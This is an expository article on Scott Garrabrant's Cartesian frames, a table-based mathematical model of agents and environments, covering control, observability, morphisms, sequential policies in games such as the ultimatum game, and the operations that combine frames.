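# Cartesian Frames: Sequential Decisions and Frames Inside Frames

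## What a Cartesian frame is

A Cartesian frame is a mathematical model of an agent and its surroundings, in the form of a table. Each row is one way the agent can be, each column is one way everything else can be, and each cell is the possible world that results from the two. Decision theorists and game theorists have long used tables of this shape, but usually with payoffs in the cells instead of worlds. A Cartesian frame describes what the agent can bring about, not what it wants or ought to do.

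Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developed the theory. His *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020) gave the basic definitions and opened a sequence of twelve posts on the AI Alignment Forum, an online venue for technical research. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021) then wrote a version for philosophers, *Cartesian Frames*, which they describe as a fragment of the framework. It covers equivalence between frames, levels of description and the relation of an agent to its parts, but control and observation appear only in the posts. They note that decision theorists normally take a set of available acts as given and ask which act is best, and they study the sets of acts themselves instead.

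### The table and its parts

Fix a set W of possible worlds. A Cartesian frame over W is a triple C = (A, E, ·), where A and E are sets and · is a function from A × E to W. The elements of A are the agent's options. Garrabrant's own term for them is "possible agents", because an option can include anything about how the agent chooses to be, and need not be a movement or an output. The elements of E are the environment states. The function ·, called the evaluation function, takes an option a and an environment state e and returns a world, written a · e. When A and E are finite, the whole frame fits in a matrix:

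| | e₁ | e₂ | e₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a₁** | w₁ | w₂ | w₃ |
| **a₂** | w₄ | w₅ | w₆ |
| **a₃** | w₇ | w₈ | w₉ |

If the agent picks a₃ and the environment is in state e₁, the world is w₇. The same world can appear in more than one of the nine entries, and most of the theory depends on these repetitions because they determine what the agent can guarantee and what is outside its power. A and E can be any size, and either can be empty.

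The evaluation function · assigns a world to each combination of row and column. People sometimes call it the "choice function", as one commenter does under the second post of the sequence, Garrabrant's *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames* (2020). This name is imprecise, because in set theory a choice function takes a set divided into parts and picks one member from each part. Functions of that kind have a separate role in the theory of frames, where they appear once part of an agent's decision passes to the environment.

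A row may be a single act or a complete policy for a year of acting, and a world may be a snapshot or an entire history. The triple includes no time steps, sensors, motor outputs, probabilities or utilities. The formalism assumes that the agent can choose freely among its rows, so a frame describes a situation from the point of view of whoever is choosing. It gives no method for determining whether a physical system contains such an agent.

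In the slides for a talk that October, Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, listed three "conceptual parents" of the theory. One is Marcus Hutter's model, in which an agent sends actions to an environment and receives observations from it, step by step. Such an agent stands outside its world much as a Cartesian soul stands outside the body, and Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, had already surveyed the difficulties that arise when the agent is part of the environment it acts on. A frame keeps the boundary between agent and environment but treats it as one of many that someone could draw through the same set of worlds. Another parent is Judea Pearl's work on causality. Pearl starts from a joint probability distribution, which records relations among many variables, and derives from it a diagram of functions with something like causal order built in. Garrabrant similarly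 hopes to derive inputs, outputs and time from the pattern of worlds in a table, but without assuming that the world is already divided into variables. The table itself comes from game theory, where the normal form of a game lists each player's strategies and the result of every combination. It leaves out the order of moves and the players' information, which the extensive form (the game tree) makes explicit. Much of the theory concerns how much of the tree one can recover from the table.

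Cartesian frames are exactly Chu spaces, which Michael Barr and his student Po-Hsiang Chu devised in the late 1970s. Mathematicians have since used Chu spaces to represent topological spaces and to give a semantics for linear logic. Garrabrant chose a new name because interpreting them in terms of agency is new and raises different mathematical questions.

### Control and observation

A property of the world, such as "it is raining", corresponds to the set S of worlds that have it. Four definitions describe how an agent can relate to such a set.

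- S is **ensurable** if there is an option a such that a · e is in S for every environment state e. In the matrix, some row lies wholly inside S.
- S is **preventable** if there is an option a such that a · e is outside S for every e, so that some row misses S altogether.
- S is **controllable** if it is both ensurable and preventable.
- S is **observable** if, for any two options a₀ and a₁, the agent also has an option that amounts to "a₀ if S, a₁ if not".

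Let if(S, a₀, a₁) be the set of all options a such that, for every e, a · e = a₀ · e if a · e is in S, and a · e = a₁ · e if a · e is outside S. The set S is observable when if(S, a₀, a₁) is nonempty for every choice of a₀ and a₁. Whether S holds is tested on a · e, the world that the conditional option itself produces. An agent whose options affect whether S holds therefore cannot observe S, as the proof below shows.

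Controllable sets correspond only partly to the outputs of older models, and observable sets only partly to the inputs. An agent that can ensure S can also ensure every superset of S, so it can ensure whatever follows logically from S. (The same does not hold for control, because a superset of a controllable set may be impossible to prevent and a subset may be impossible to ensure.) Observable sets are closed under complement, union and intersection. Swapping a₀ and a₁ proves this for complements. For the union of two observable sets S and T, there is an option a₂ in if(S, a₀, a₁) and then an option a₃ in if(T, a₀, a₂). In T-worlds a₃ matches a₀. Elsewhere it matches a₂, which matches a₀ in S-worlds and a₁ in the rest, so a₃ is the option needed for S ∪ T. Closure under intersection follows from closure under union and complement. An agent in this theory thus observes everything that follows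 from its observations, whereas the usual models separate raw sensory data from what the agent can work out.

Deleting columns from the table keeps controllable sets controllable and observable sets observable. Adding rows also keeps controllable sets controllable, but it can make an observable set unobservable, because each new row adds pairs of options, and the agent needs a conditional option for every pair.

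### The umbrella in three versions

Garrabrant's running example has an agent who may carry an umbrella (u) or not (n), in a world where it may rain (r) or be sunny (s). The four worlds are ur, us, nr and ns. In the first version the agent decides without seeing the weather:

| | r | s |
|---|---|---|
| **u** | ur | us |
| **n** | nr | ns |

The controllable sets are {ur, us} (carrying the umbrella) and {nr, ns} (not carrying it). The only observable sets are the empty set and W, which every agent observes trivially. Rain, the set {ur, nr}, is not observable because the agent would need the option "u if it rains, n if not", and the table has no row with the entries ur, ns.

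If the agent sees the weather before choosing, its options become policies, and the frame gains two rows, one for carrying the umbrella exactly when it rains (u↔r) and one for carrying it exactly when it is sunny (u↔s).

| | r | s |
|---|---|---|
| **u** | ur | us |
| **n** | nr | ns |
| **u↔r** | ur | ns |
| **u↔s** | nr | us |

There are now four controllable sets, {ur, us}, {nr, ns}, {ur, ns} and {nr, us}, and the observable sets are the empty set, {ur, nr}, {us, ns} and W. The agent observes whether it is raining and now also controls whether its umbrella matches the weather. Nothing in the table marks some rows as basic acts and others as policies built out of them. We could treat u and n as the basic acts and the other two rows as conditional policies, or we could start from "match the rain" and "match the sun" and describe "always carry the umbrella" as the conditional policy that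 matches in rain and mismatches in sun. Garrabrant deliberately favours neither description.

The third version adds an environment state m, in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born. Every row of this new column contains the same new world, also called m.

| | r | s | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| **u** | ur | us | m |
| **n** | nr | ns | m |
| **u↔r** | ur | ns | m |
| **u↔s** | nr | us | m |

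No set is controllable any more. Every row contains m, so an ensurable set must include m and a preventable set must exclude it. The agent can still ensure {ur, us, m}, which amounts to "if there is no meteor, I carry an umbrella", but it cannot prevent that set, since the meteor would make it true. The observable sets have grown to eight: the empty set, {ur, nr}, {us, ns}, {m}, {ur, nr, us, ns}, {ur, nr, m}, {us, ns, m} and W. So the agent counts as observing the meteor in a world where the agent never existed. This is because all the rows agree in column m, so the agent meets whatever a conditional policy requires there, regardless of its choice. The result is awkward under the everyday meaning of "observe". Garrabrant's meaning is closer to "what can my choice depend on?", and where the choice makes no difference, nothing limits what it can depend on. Deleting the meteor's column restores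 the lost control, and the resulting frame describes the agent on the assumption that no meteor comes.

### Why no set is both controllable and observable

No set appears on both lists in any of the three versions. The separation is sharpest in two extreme tables built from the same four worlds. If the agent has a single row reading ur, nr, us, ns, it controls no sets and observes every set. If the environment has a single column with those four entries, the agent picks the world, so it controls every set except the empty set and W, and observes only those two. An all-powerful agent's inability to observe any other set may seem strange, but it follows from a general theorem whose proof uses a lemma about columns.

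**Lemma.** If S is observable, then each column of the matrix lies either entirely inside S or entirely outside it.

*Proof.* Suppose some column e is mixed, so that a₀ · e is outside S and a₁ · e is inside S for some options a₀ and a₁. Since S is observable, there is an option a in if(S, a₀, a₁). Consider the world a · e. If it is in S, then a · e = a₀ · e, which is outside S. If it is outside S, then a · e = a₁ · e, which is inside S. Either way there is a contradiction, so no column is mixed. □

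**Theorem.** If the environment is nonempty, no set is both controllable and observable.

*Proof.* Suppose S is controllable, and take any environment state e. Because S is ensurable, some option a₁ puts a₁ · e inside S. Because S is preventable, some option a₀ puts a₀ · e outside S. Column e is therefore mixed, and by the lemma S is not observable. □

The contradiction in the lemma has the form of the liar paradox. For example, an agent might have two options, a₀ and a₁, in an environment with one state, where a₀ leads to w₀ and a₁ leads to w₁. The policy "if the world is w₁, do a₀, and otherwise do a₁" would make the world w₀ exactly when it is w₁. The agent has no row for this policy, and no row that could be added would carry it out.

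The condition on the environment matters because, with no columns and at least one row, every claim about "all environment states" is vacuously true, so every set is both controllable and observable. The converse of the lemma is false. In the first umbrella table, the column alone determines whether it rains, but rain is not observable because the agent lacks the conditional rows.

The same argument gives a slightly stronger result. Suppose S is observable and merely ensurable. Then some row has an element of S in every column, and by the lemma every column lies wholly inside S. Every world in the table therefore belongs to S, so an agent can both ensure and observe S only if S is inevitable. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* suggests from all this that the facts an agent observes come in some sense before the facts it controls, although the definition of a frame doesn't mention time.

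### Comparing and transforming frames

So far each frame has stood alone. To compare two of them one needs a notion of map, and the standard one for Chu spaces is the morphism. Let C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆) be frames over the same W. A morphism from C to D is a pair of functions, g from A to B and h from F to E, such that

a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f for every a in A and every f in F.

This equation is the adjointness condition. The map g sends options of C to options of D, and h sends environment states of D to environment states of C. Under this condition, an option of C and an environment state of D give the same world whether we translate the option into D and evaluate there, or translate the environment state into C and evaluate there. A morphism thus works as an interface through which the agent of C can act in the environment of D.

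Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a driver choosing between a seaside road and a highway. Each entry in her table is a number for how much she likes that outcome. The seaside road gives 1 in rain, 5 in cloud and 7 in sun, and the highway gives 5 in all three. If she discovers a country road worth 6 in any weather, her table gains a row. Sending each old road and each kind of weather to itself is then a morphism from the old frame to the new one. There is no morphism back, because no entry in the old table is 6.

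When a morphism from C to D exists, D's agent can ensure everything C's agent can, so it can be thought of as at least as strong. An agent can be stronger because it has more options or because its environment has fewer. *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames* illustrates both with a student before a test. Yesterday she could also have copied another student's answers, so yesterday's frame has an extra row. If she learned that her teacher was demanding, her frame would lose some columns. Morphisms run from her present frame to both of the others, but none runs between those two, so neither agent counts as stronger than the other. One frame can even be seen as both a strengthening and a weakening of another. Suppose the outcome is y if agent and environment both extend a hand and x otherwise, and compare this with a frame whose only entry is x. Morphisms run both ways between them. The small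 frame is the large one with a promise from the environment not to extend its hand, and it is also the large one with a commitment by the agent not to extend its own. Garrabrant knows of no efficient general method for deciding whether a morphism exists between two given frames, and conjectures that the problem might be NP-complete.

Since morphisms in both directions do not make two frames the same, sameness needs a definition of its own. Two rows are duplicates if they have the same entry in every column, and likewise for columns. Delete the duplicates from a frame and what remains is its biextensional collapse. Two frames are biextensionally equivalent, written C ≃ D, when their collapses match up to relabelling of rows and columns. For example:

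| Frame | Rows |
|---|---|
| C | (w₀, w₁, w₁), (w₂, w₃, w₃), (w₀, w₁, w₁) |
| D | (w₀, w₁), (w₂, w₃) |

Here C has a repeated row and a repeated column, and deleting one of each leaves D. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that the relation coincides with homotopy equivalence, which is defined using only morphisms. Two morphisms (g₀, h₀) and (g₁, h₁) between the same frames are homotopic if (g₀, h₁) is also a morphism. Two frames are homotopy equivalent if there are morphisms in both directions whose composites, in either order, are homotopic to the identity. This definition makes the proofs easier, though the one based on duplicates is easier to check by eye.

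Under this equivalence, two options count as different only if they lead to different worlds for some state of the environment, and the labels on rows and columns don't matter. Suppose an agent decides both whether to go for a walk and whether to think about red or green. If the worlds in W include the agent's thoughts, the agent has four distinct rows. If they don't, the rows come in identical pairs and collapse to two. Deleting duplicate rows and columns doesn't change which sets are controllable or observable.

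The dual of a frame C = (A, E, ·), written C*, swaps the agent and the environment: C* = (E, A, ⋆), where e ⋆ a = a · e. This transposes the matrix, so taking the dual twice restores the original frame. The two extreme tables above are duals of each other, since transposing the bystander's single row gives the single column that faces the all-powerful agent. The formalism is symmetrical between agent and environment, but Garrabrant admits that the interpretation is less clearly so. A "possible" option is one the agent could freely take, while a "possible" environment state may only be one the agent cannot rule out, in which case taking the dual swaps what the agent can choose with what it is uncertain about.

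Given a function p from the set of worlds W onto a smaller set V, the coarsened frame p°(C) keeps the options A and environment states E of C but replaces each entry a · e with p(a · e). Suppose a person can ask for chocolate or not, and the snacks available are only an orange, only an apple, an orange and chocolate, or an apple and chocolate. If the person likes either fruit to degree 2 and chocolate to degree 3, replacing each snack with its value makes the two fruit-only columns identical and the two chocolate columns identical. The 2 × 4 table is then equivalent to a 2 × 2 table with rows (2, 3) and (2, 2).

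Garrabrant and colleagues connect this to a problem of Leonard Savage's, who asked what assures us that the best act in a simplified "small world" would still be best in a more detailed one. Frames let us state how two such descriptions are related. In this theory, what an agent observes depends on how finely one describes the world. In the first umbrella table, for example, the agent chooses without seeing the weather. If we drop the umbrella from the description and keep only the weather, both rows become r, s. The agent now has in effect one option, and rain has become observable to an agent who could not observe it before.

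## A sequence of decisions as one choice of policy

Every table so far describes a single choice, but most agents choose more than once. Someone who decides whether to carry an umbrella this morning will decide again tomorrow, knowing how today went. The definition of a frame doesn't allow us to represent this by applying the evaluation function a second time, to the result of the first decision.

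### Why the evaluation function does not repeat

The function · takes an option and an environment state. The world a · e is neither, so we cannot apply · to it. In the umbrella example, u · r = ur. The expression ur · s is undefined because ur is not an option (a row of the table), and u · ur is undefined because ur is not an environment state (a column).

Some models of choice do repeat in this way. In a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decisions, a transition rule takes the current state and an act and gives the next state. Because the output is also a state, the modeller can apply the rule again for as many steps as she likes. A frame has no current state for such a rule to update.

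We could make the expression well formed by letting W and A be the same set, but it still wouldn't represent a later decision. On the reading that matters here, a world is a complete history. If tomorrow's umbrella matters at all, then the world that · returns already includes it, and there is no further decision to evaluate. (Evaluation functions can nest when the worlds of one frame are the options of another, but the two functions then belong to different frames.)

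### From acts to policies

Suppose instead that the worlds of the first frame are only snapshots, which leave something still to be decided. Let the first decision be a frame (A, E, ·) over a set V of snapshots. For each snapshot v there is a second frame (Aᵥ, Eᵥ, ·ᵥ), a table whose entries are complete histories. The snapshot that results from the first decision determines which table the agent and the environment face next, but it is not a row or column of that table.

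All the tables then fold into one frame over histories. An option of the combined frame is a pair (a, α), where a is a first act and α assigns to every snapshot v an act α(v) from Aᵥ. An environment state is likewise a pair (e, ε). The evaluation function of the combined frame is

(a, α) ◇ (e, ε) = α(v) ·ᵥ ε(v), where v = a · e.

The pair (a, α) is a policy. It fixes what the agent does first and what it would do next in every situation that could arise. We can repeat the construction for any finite number of decisions. Rohin Shah describes the same construction in his Alignment Newsletter summary of the Cartesian Frames sequence, with policies as the options and histories as the worlds.

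The columns also have to become policies, each specifying how the environment would respond to whatever the agent does. If the agent is only choosing whether to carry an umbrella, a column could just list the weather on two successive days, because the weather doesn't depend on that choice. A fixed list is not enough when the environment is an opponent who retaliates, because the opponent's second move depends on the agent's first.

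The agent's knowledge at each point determines which rows exist. If the agent sees the whole snapshot before its second act, every function α is available. If it cannot tell two snapshots apart, it can use only functions that give the same act at both, so the frame has fewer rows. The first two umbrella tables differ in just this way.

The same conversion yields the normal form of a game, also called the strategic form. The textbook treatment *Sequential Games* (2026) defines a history as a sequence of action profiles, each listing one act per player. A player with nothing to decide at some stage has "wait" as the only feasible act, so moves in turn are a special case of simultaneous moves. The same text says a strategy can be read as a complete description of how a player behaves given the information received, or as the player's own contingent plan. The two coincide for a player who always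 carries out the plan, and the normal form uses the description of behaviour. A row of a frame is also closest to a description of behaviour, since Garrabrant takes an option to be a way the agent can be. A policy can appear as a row only if the agent can be the kind of agent that follows it to the end.

One row can cover any length of time. *Time in Cartesian Frames*, the last post of Garrabrant's sequence, describes a prisoner's dilemma (a game in which each of two players either cooperates or defects) where cooperating requires pushing a button every day for five years. "Push the button every day for five years" can be a single element of A. The table doesn't divide that row into years or mark where the agent might have stopped. If stopping in the third year is possible and makes a difference to the world, it is another row.

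### The ultimatum game as a table

Garrabrant illustrates the conversion with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division of some money and the other accepts or rejects it. Here the sum is 12, and the proposer offers the responder either 6 or 3. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. As a tree, the game starts with the proposer's choice between the two offers, and after each offer the responder chooses whether to accept or reject it, so there are four paths through the tree.

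The responder has two possible decision points with two acts at each, which makes 2 × 2 = 4 policies. From the responder's side the frame is as follows, with the proposer's payoff first in each cell:

| | Offer 6 | Offer 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Accept 6, accept 3** | 6, 6 | 9, 3 |
| **Accept 6, reject 3** | 6, 6 | 0, 0 |
| **Reject 6, accept 3** | 0, 0 | 9, 3 |
| **Reject 6, reject 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

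The proposer moves without seeing anything, so the proposer's policies are just the two offers. Transposing the table gives the proposer's frame, in which the responder's four policies are the columns.

The payoffs record less than the history does, because 0, 0 can follow either offer. If we replace each payoff pair with the full history, the table becomes:

| | Offer 6 | Offer 3 |
|---|---|---|
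| **Accept 6, accept 3** | 6 accepted | 3 accepted |
| **Accept 6, reject 3** | 6 accepted | 3 rejected |
| **Reject 6, accept 3** | 6 rejected | 3 accepted |
| **Reject 6, reject 3** | 6 rejected | 3 rejected |

Apart from the names and the order of the rows, this is the table of the agent who sees the weather before choosing whether to carry an umbrella. The offer corresponds to the weather, and the set of worlds in which the offer was 6 is observable. In the payoff version, no set of worlds corresponds to "the offer was 6", because 0, 0 would have to be both inside it and outside it. The responder in that version observes only what is trivially true or false. In the earlier example, leaving the umbrella out of the description made the rain observable to the weather-blind agent. Here a coarser description removes an observation, which is a good reason to let the worlds be whole histories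 when a frame is meant to represent decisions in sequence.

Each additional possible offer doubles the number of responder policies, so the table grows quickly. In an example from *Extensive Games and Subgame Perfect Equilibrium* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2001), two people divide two apples, with three possible proposals. The responder has eight policies, from accepting every proposal to rejecting every proposal, so the table has 24 cells, although the game has only six complete histories.

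### Counting policies in a repeated game

The responder in the ultimatum game moves only once. When an agent moves more than once, a full policy also includes instructions that the agent will never use. Osborne and Rubinstein give a small game in which player 1 starts with A or B, and B ends the game. After A, player 2 chooses C or D, and after C, player 1 chooses E or F. Player 1 has four strategies, AE, AF, BE and BF, even though starting with B means never choosing between E and F. In a frame over histories, the rows BE and BF are duplicates because they have the outcome B in both columns, so the biextensional collapse leaves three rows.

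The same thing happens on a larger scale in repeated games. Suppose the agent and its opponent each choose 0 or 1 simultaneously in every round, and both see the result before the next round. With one round, the agent has two policies and the game has four possible histories.

In two rounds the agent has five possible decision points, one at the start and one after each of the four results of round one. With a binary choice at each there are 2⁵ = 32 full policies. Now take four of them, writing 01 for the result in which the agent played 0 and the opponent played 1:

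| | First move | After 00 | After 01 | After 10 | After 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **p₁** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **p₂** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **p₃** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **p₄** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under all four policies, the agent opens with 0 and then copies the opponent's first move. The policies differ only in what the agent would do after opening with 1, which never happens. They produce the same history against any opponent policy, so their rows are identical. Every full policy belongs to such a group of four, because the agent's first move rules out two of the four results of round one, and the binary instructions for those two results are never used. The 32 rows therefore reduce to 32 / 4 = 8 distinct rows. We can also count the eight directly, as two opening moves, times two replies to an opponent who opened with 0, times two replies to an opponent who opened with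 1.

The opponent's 32 columns merge into eight in the same way. The merged table has 64 cells and 16 different histories. Each history appears in the four cells where two rows cross two columns.

For T rounds, the merged policies need an instruction only for each sequence of moves the opponent might have made, since the policy itself already fixes the agent's own past moves. Before round one there is one such sequence (the empty one), before round two there are two, before round three four, and so on. The number of instructions is

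1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(T−1) = 2^T − 1,

and since each is a binary choice, the number of distinct policies is 2^(2^T − 1). If N(T) is this number, then N(T + 1) = 2 × N(T)², because an agent facing one more round picks an opening move and then one T-round policy for each of the opponent's two possible opening moves. The number of histories is only 4^T, since each round has four possible results.

There are far more full policies, because each one needs an instruction for every history that could precede a decision, for a total of 1 + 4 + … + 4^(T−1) = (4^T − 1)/3 instructions.

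| Rounds | Histories | Full policies | Policies after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 16 | 32 | 8 |
| 3 | 64 | 2,097,152 | 128 |
| 4 | 256 | about 3.9 × 10²⁵ | 32,768 |

For five rounds the merged count is 2³¹, or 2,147,483,648. This fits the textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games*, which credits Sugden with observing that each player in a five-round prisoner's dilemma has over two billion strategies. The chapter describes a strategy as a rule that depends on what both players did in every earlier period. Taken literally, that description gives the full count of 2³⁴¹, a number with 103 digits, so the two billion must be the count of merged policies.

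Even after merging, the table is a wasteful way to store a game. Four rounds produce 256 histories, but the table has 32,768 rows and as many columns. That makes more than a billion cells, and each history appears in over four million of them. The table's size matters little for proofs about frames in general, but nobody would write one down for any but the shortest games.

Whether two policies merge also depends on the columns. In the repeated game, every column represents an opponent who responds only to moves the agent has made. Suppose we add a column for an opponent who can read the agent's whole policy and opens with 1 only if that policy plays 1 after the result 11. Then p₁ and p₂ lead to different histories and are no longer duplicates.

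Osborne and Rubinstein keep the idle instructions because they study whether a player would still want to follow a strategy at each point of the game, including points that the strategy itself excludes. They suggest reading the instructions for those points as the other players' beliefs about what this player would do after departing from the plan. They add that these instructions would be unnecessary if the only solution of interest were Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing only their own strategy. A frame contains no preferences and no solution concept. It only has to specify the history that each pair of policies produces, so the merged rows are enough.

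### What the unlabelled table no longer shows

A reader can still tell from a row labelled "accept 6, reject 3" that the offer came before the answer. But biextensional equivalence ignores labels, so only the pattern of worlds is left. Osborne and Rubinstein describe the timing structure as "lost" in the strategic form. Niederle explains in *Game Theory Refresher* that players in a normal-form game choose their strategies simultaneously, so there is no first mover.

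Different sequences of events can therefore produce the same table. Suppose the responder in the ultimatum game sets a machine in advance to one of four programmes, and the machine then answers the offer. The proposer does not see the setting. If the worlds record only the offer and the answer, this frame is identical to the one in which the responder hears the offer before deciding. Similarly, in the first umbrella table, the agent may have packed before the weather was settled, or afterwards without looking outside.

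Garrabrant's hope of recovering the tree therefore rests on the repetitions in the unlabelled table, and he asks when they are enough to reveal the order of moves and what the players knew. In a later interview, AXRP's *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), he singled out time as the notion he had most wanted to derive. (Game theorists have their own methods for recovering information from the normal form.)

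The ultimatum game shows what such an inference could look like. In the table of histories, no world appears in both columns, and the four rows contain every combination of one world from each column. Even without labels, we can tell that the agent's choice can depend on the column. This pattern shows that the answer can depend on the offer, but not that the offer comes first in time, since the responder in the machine example acts first.

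Tables of histories also have a regularity that other frames may lack. If two pairs of policies produce the same history, swapping columns between the pairs produces that history again, because both sides would still follow it step by step. The cells containing any one history therefore form a rectangle if we rearrange the rows and columns suitably. Garrabrant calls frames with this property partitions into rectangles, and suspects that one can prove considerably more about them than about frames in general. The payoff version of the ultimatum game lacks the property, because its cells with 0, 0 do not form a rectangle.

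Facts that an agent learns partway through are harder to express. In the two-round game, the agent's second move can depend on the opponent's first, but the set of worlds in which the opponent opens with 0 is not observable. For it to be observable, the agent would need, for any two policies, a third that acts like the first policy if the opponent opens with 0 and like the second otherwise. If the two policies have different opening moves, the agent would have to choose its opening based on a move it has not yet seen. The Alignment Newsletter gives a chess example of the same problem. Black's first move is not observable in White's frame for the whole game, even though White knows it when making the second move. The definition of an observable set applies to the entire policy at once and does not include a time. To express that White observes Black's reply after the first move, Garrabrant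 treats White's first move as part of the environment and looks at the choices that remain.

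## How two frames combine

If we treat White's first move as part of the environment, the single player of the original frame becomes two, one who makes the first move and one who makes all the others. To describe how these two agents relate to the original player, we need operations that build one frame out of two. Garrabrant takes five such operations, and their symbols, from linear logic, a system in which a proof may normally use each assumption only once.

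*Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames* (2020), the seventh post of Garrabrant's sequence, illustrates three of the five with a mining robot and a drilling robot. Each robot normally runs by itself, but an AI supervisor can override it and make its decisions. If C is the mining robot's frame and D the drilling robot's, the supervisor's frame depends on the arrangement:

- **Sum, C ⊕ D.** The supervisor decides which robot to take over and what that robot does. The other robot runs by itself.
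- **Product, C & D.** Something in the supervisor's environment, such as a human operator, decides which robot the supervisor takes over. The supervisor decides what that robot does.
- **Tensor, C ⊗ D.** The supervisor controls both robots at once.

The post gives no tables for the robots, so suppose the mining robot either mines (m) or waits (w), the drilling robot either drills (d) or waits (w), and a world records what both do. In the world mw, for example, the mining robot mines and the drilling robot waits.

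| C (mining robot) | d | w |
|---|---|---|
| **m** | md | mw |
| **w** | wd | ww |

| D (drilling robot) | m | w |
|---|---|---|
| **d** | md | wd |
| **w** | mw | ww |

Each robot is the whole of the other's environment here, so each table is the transpose of the other.

### The sum and the product

Let C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆) be frames over the same W. Their sum is

The sum of two Cartesian frames C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆) over the same world is C ⊕ D = (A ⊔ B, E × F, ⋄). The agent chooses an element of either A or B, and the environment chooses a pair (e, f) from E × F. The outcome is a ⋄ (e, f) = a · e if the agent chooses a in A, and b ⋄ (e, f) = b ⋆ f if it chooses b in B.

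The set A ⊔ B contains every option of either agent, and keeps options of the two agents apart even if they share a name. For the robots this gives the supervisor four options:

| C ⊕ D | d, m | d, w | w, m | w, w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **mining robot: m** | md | md | mw | mw |
| **mining robot: w** | wd | wd | ww | ww |
| **drilling robot: d** | md | wd | md | wd |
| **drilling robot: w** | mw | ww | mw | ww |

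Each column has two parts because it must determine a world whichever robot the supervisor takes over. In the column "d, w", the drilling robot drills if it runs by itself, and the mining robot waits if it runs by itself. The supervisor takes over one robot, so only the other robot's part matters.

The supervisor can do anything that either robot could do, so it is at least as strong as both. *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames* proves that it is the weakest such agent. Suppose K is the frame of another agent at least as strong as both robots, with a morphism (g₀, h₀) from C to K and a morphism (g₁, h₁) from D to K. We get a morphism from C ⊕ D to K by using g₀ on the mining robot's options and g₁ on the drilling robot's, and sending each environment state k of K to the pair (h₀(k), h₁(k)). The supervisor still cannot guarantee that both robots work, because no row has md in every column.

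The two agents in a sum can also be the same person described in two ways. In Garrabrant's example, Rebecca the chess player is considering which opening to use, while Rebecca the eater is considering putting her plate on the chessboard and having lunch. Their sum is a Rebecca who can also decide whether to play chess.

In the product, the operator decides which robot the supervisor gets, so the supervisor needs a plan for each case:

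C & D = (A × B, E ⊔ F, ⋄), where (a, b) ⋄ e = a · e for e in E, and (a, b) ⋄ f = b ⋆ f for f in F.

| C & D | mining robot, other does d | mining robot, other does w | drilling robot, other does m | drilling robot, other does w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **m, d** | md | mw | md | wd |
| **m, w** | md | mw | mw | ww |
| **w, d** | wd | ww | md | wd |
| **w, w** | wd | ww | mw | ww |

The row "m, d" is the plan to mine with the mining robot and drill with the drilling robot. The column determines which half of the plan the supervisor carries out.

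The four-row umbrella table is a product too, as Garrabrant shows in his slides. One frame has the single column ur, nr, for an agent who chooses whether to carry an umbrella in the rain. The other has the single column us, ns, for the same choice in the sun. Their product has a row for each pair of choices. The pairs (u, u) and (n, n) are the unconditional options, while (u, n) and (n, u) depend on the weather. Because the product includes these conditional options, it later gives another way to define observation.

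Sum and product are the same operation with the roles of agent and environment swapped, since C & D = (C* ⊕ D*)*. The agent of C & D is therefore the strongest agent that is no stronger than the agent of C or the agent of D. The supervisor under the operator is weaker than the mining robot in this sense, because it must also be ready in case it gets the drilling robot.

### The tensor

A supervisor who controls both robots chooses an option for each, so the agent of the tensor is A × B. Neither E nor F can be the team's environment, because each robot's frame counts the other robot as part of the environment, and the supervisor now makes that other robot's choices too.

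Consider what remains of the mining robot's environment when the drilling robot joins the team. It is whatever turns the drilling robot's option into a full environment state for the mining robot, which is a function h from B to E. From the drilling robot's side, the same surroundings are a function g from A to F. The two descriptions must lead to the same world whatever the robots do:

a · h(b) = b ⋆ g(a) for every a in A and b in B.

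This is the adjointness condition for a morphism from C to D*, since F takes the agent's place in the dual and B takes the environment's. If hom(C, D*) is the set of all such morphisms, the tensor is

C ⊗ D = (A × B, hom(C, D*), ⋄), where (a, b) ⋄ (g, h) = a · h(b) = b ⋆ g(a).

We can work out the robots' tensor by hand. There are four possible functions g and four possible functions h, which makes 16 pairs to test.

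Suppose the supervisor picks m and d. Then m · h(d) is either md or mw, because those are the entries in row m of C. Likewise, d ⋆ g(m) is either md or wd. The two must be equal, so both are md, which means h(d) = d and g(m) = m.

Suppose instead that both robots wait. Then w · h(w) is wd or ww, and w ⋆ g(w) is mw or ww. They can be equal only if both are ww, so h(w) = w and g(w) = w.

This fixes both functions, and the equations for the other two pairs of options also hold. Only one of the 16 pairs is a morphism, so the tensor has one column:

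| C ⊗ D | the only column |
|---|---|
| **m, d** | md |
| **m, w** | mw |
| **w, d** | wd |
| **w, w** | ww |

The supervisor picks the world, which is the right result because a world in this example consists only of what the two robots do.

Anything outside the team that affects the world appears as extra columns. *Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames* computes such a tensor for an example in which Jack, Kate and Luke vote simultaneously on whether to hold a party. Each world lists who voted in favour, so there are eight worlds. Each voter's frame has two rows and four columns. Of the 256 pairs of functions to consider for Jack and Kate, two are morphisms, one for each way Luke can vote. The tensor of Jack's and Kate's frames is Luke's frame transposed, as expected if Luke's environment consists of the other two voters.

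We can also describe the columns of a tensor without mentioning morphisms. Draw a grid with a row for each option in A and a column for each option in B, and fill it with worlds. The filled grid is a column of the tensor if fixing any b leaves a column of C, and fixing any a leaves a column of D. (If C or D has duplicate columns, several morphisms may fill the grid in the same way, and the tensor then has duplicates too.)

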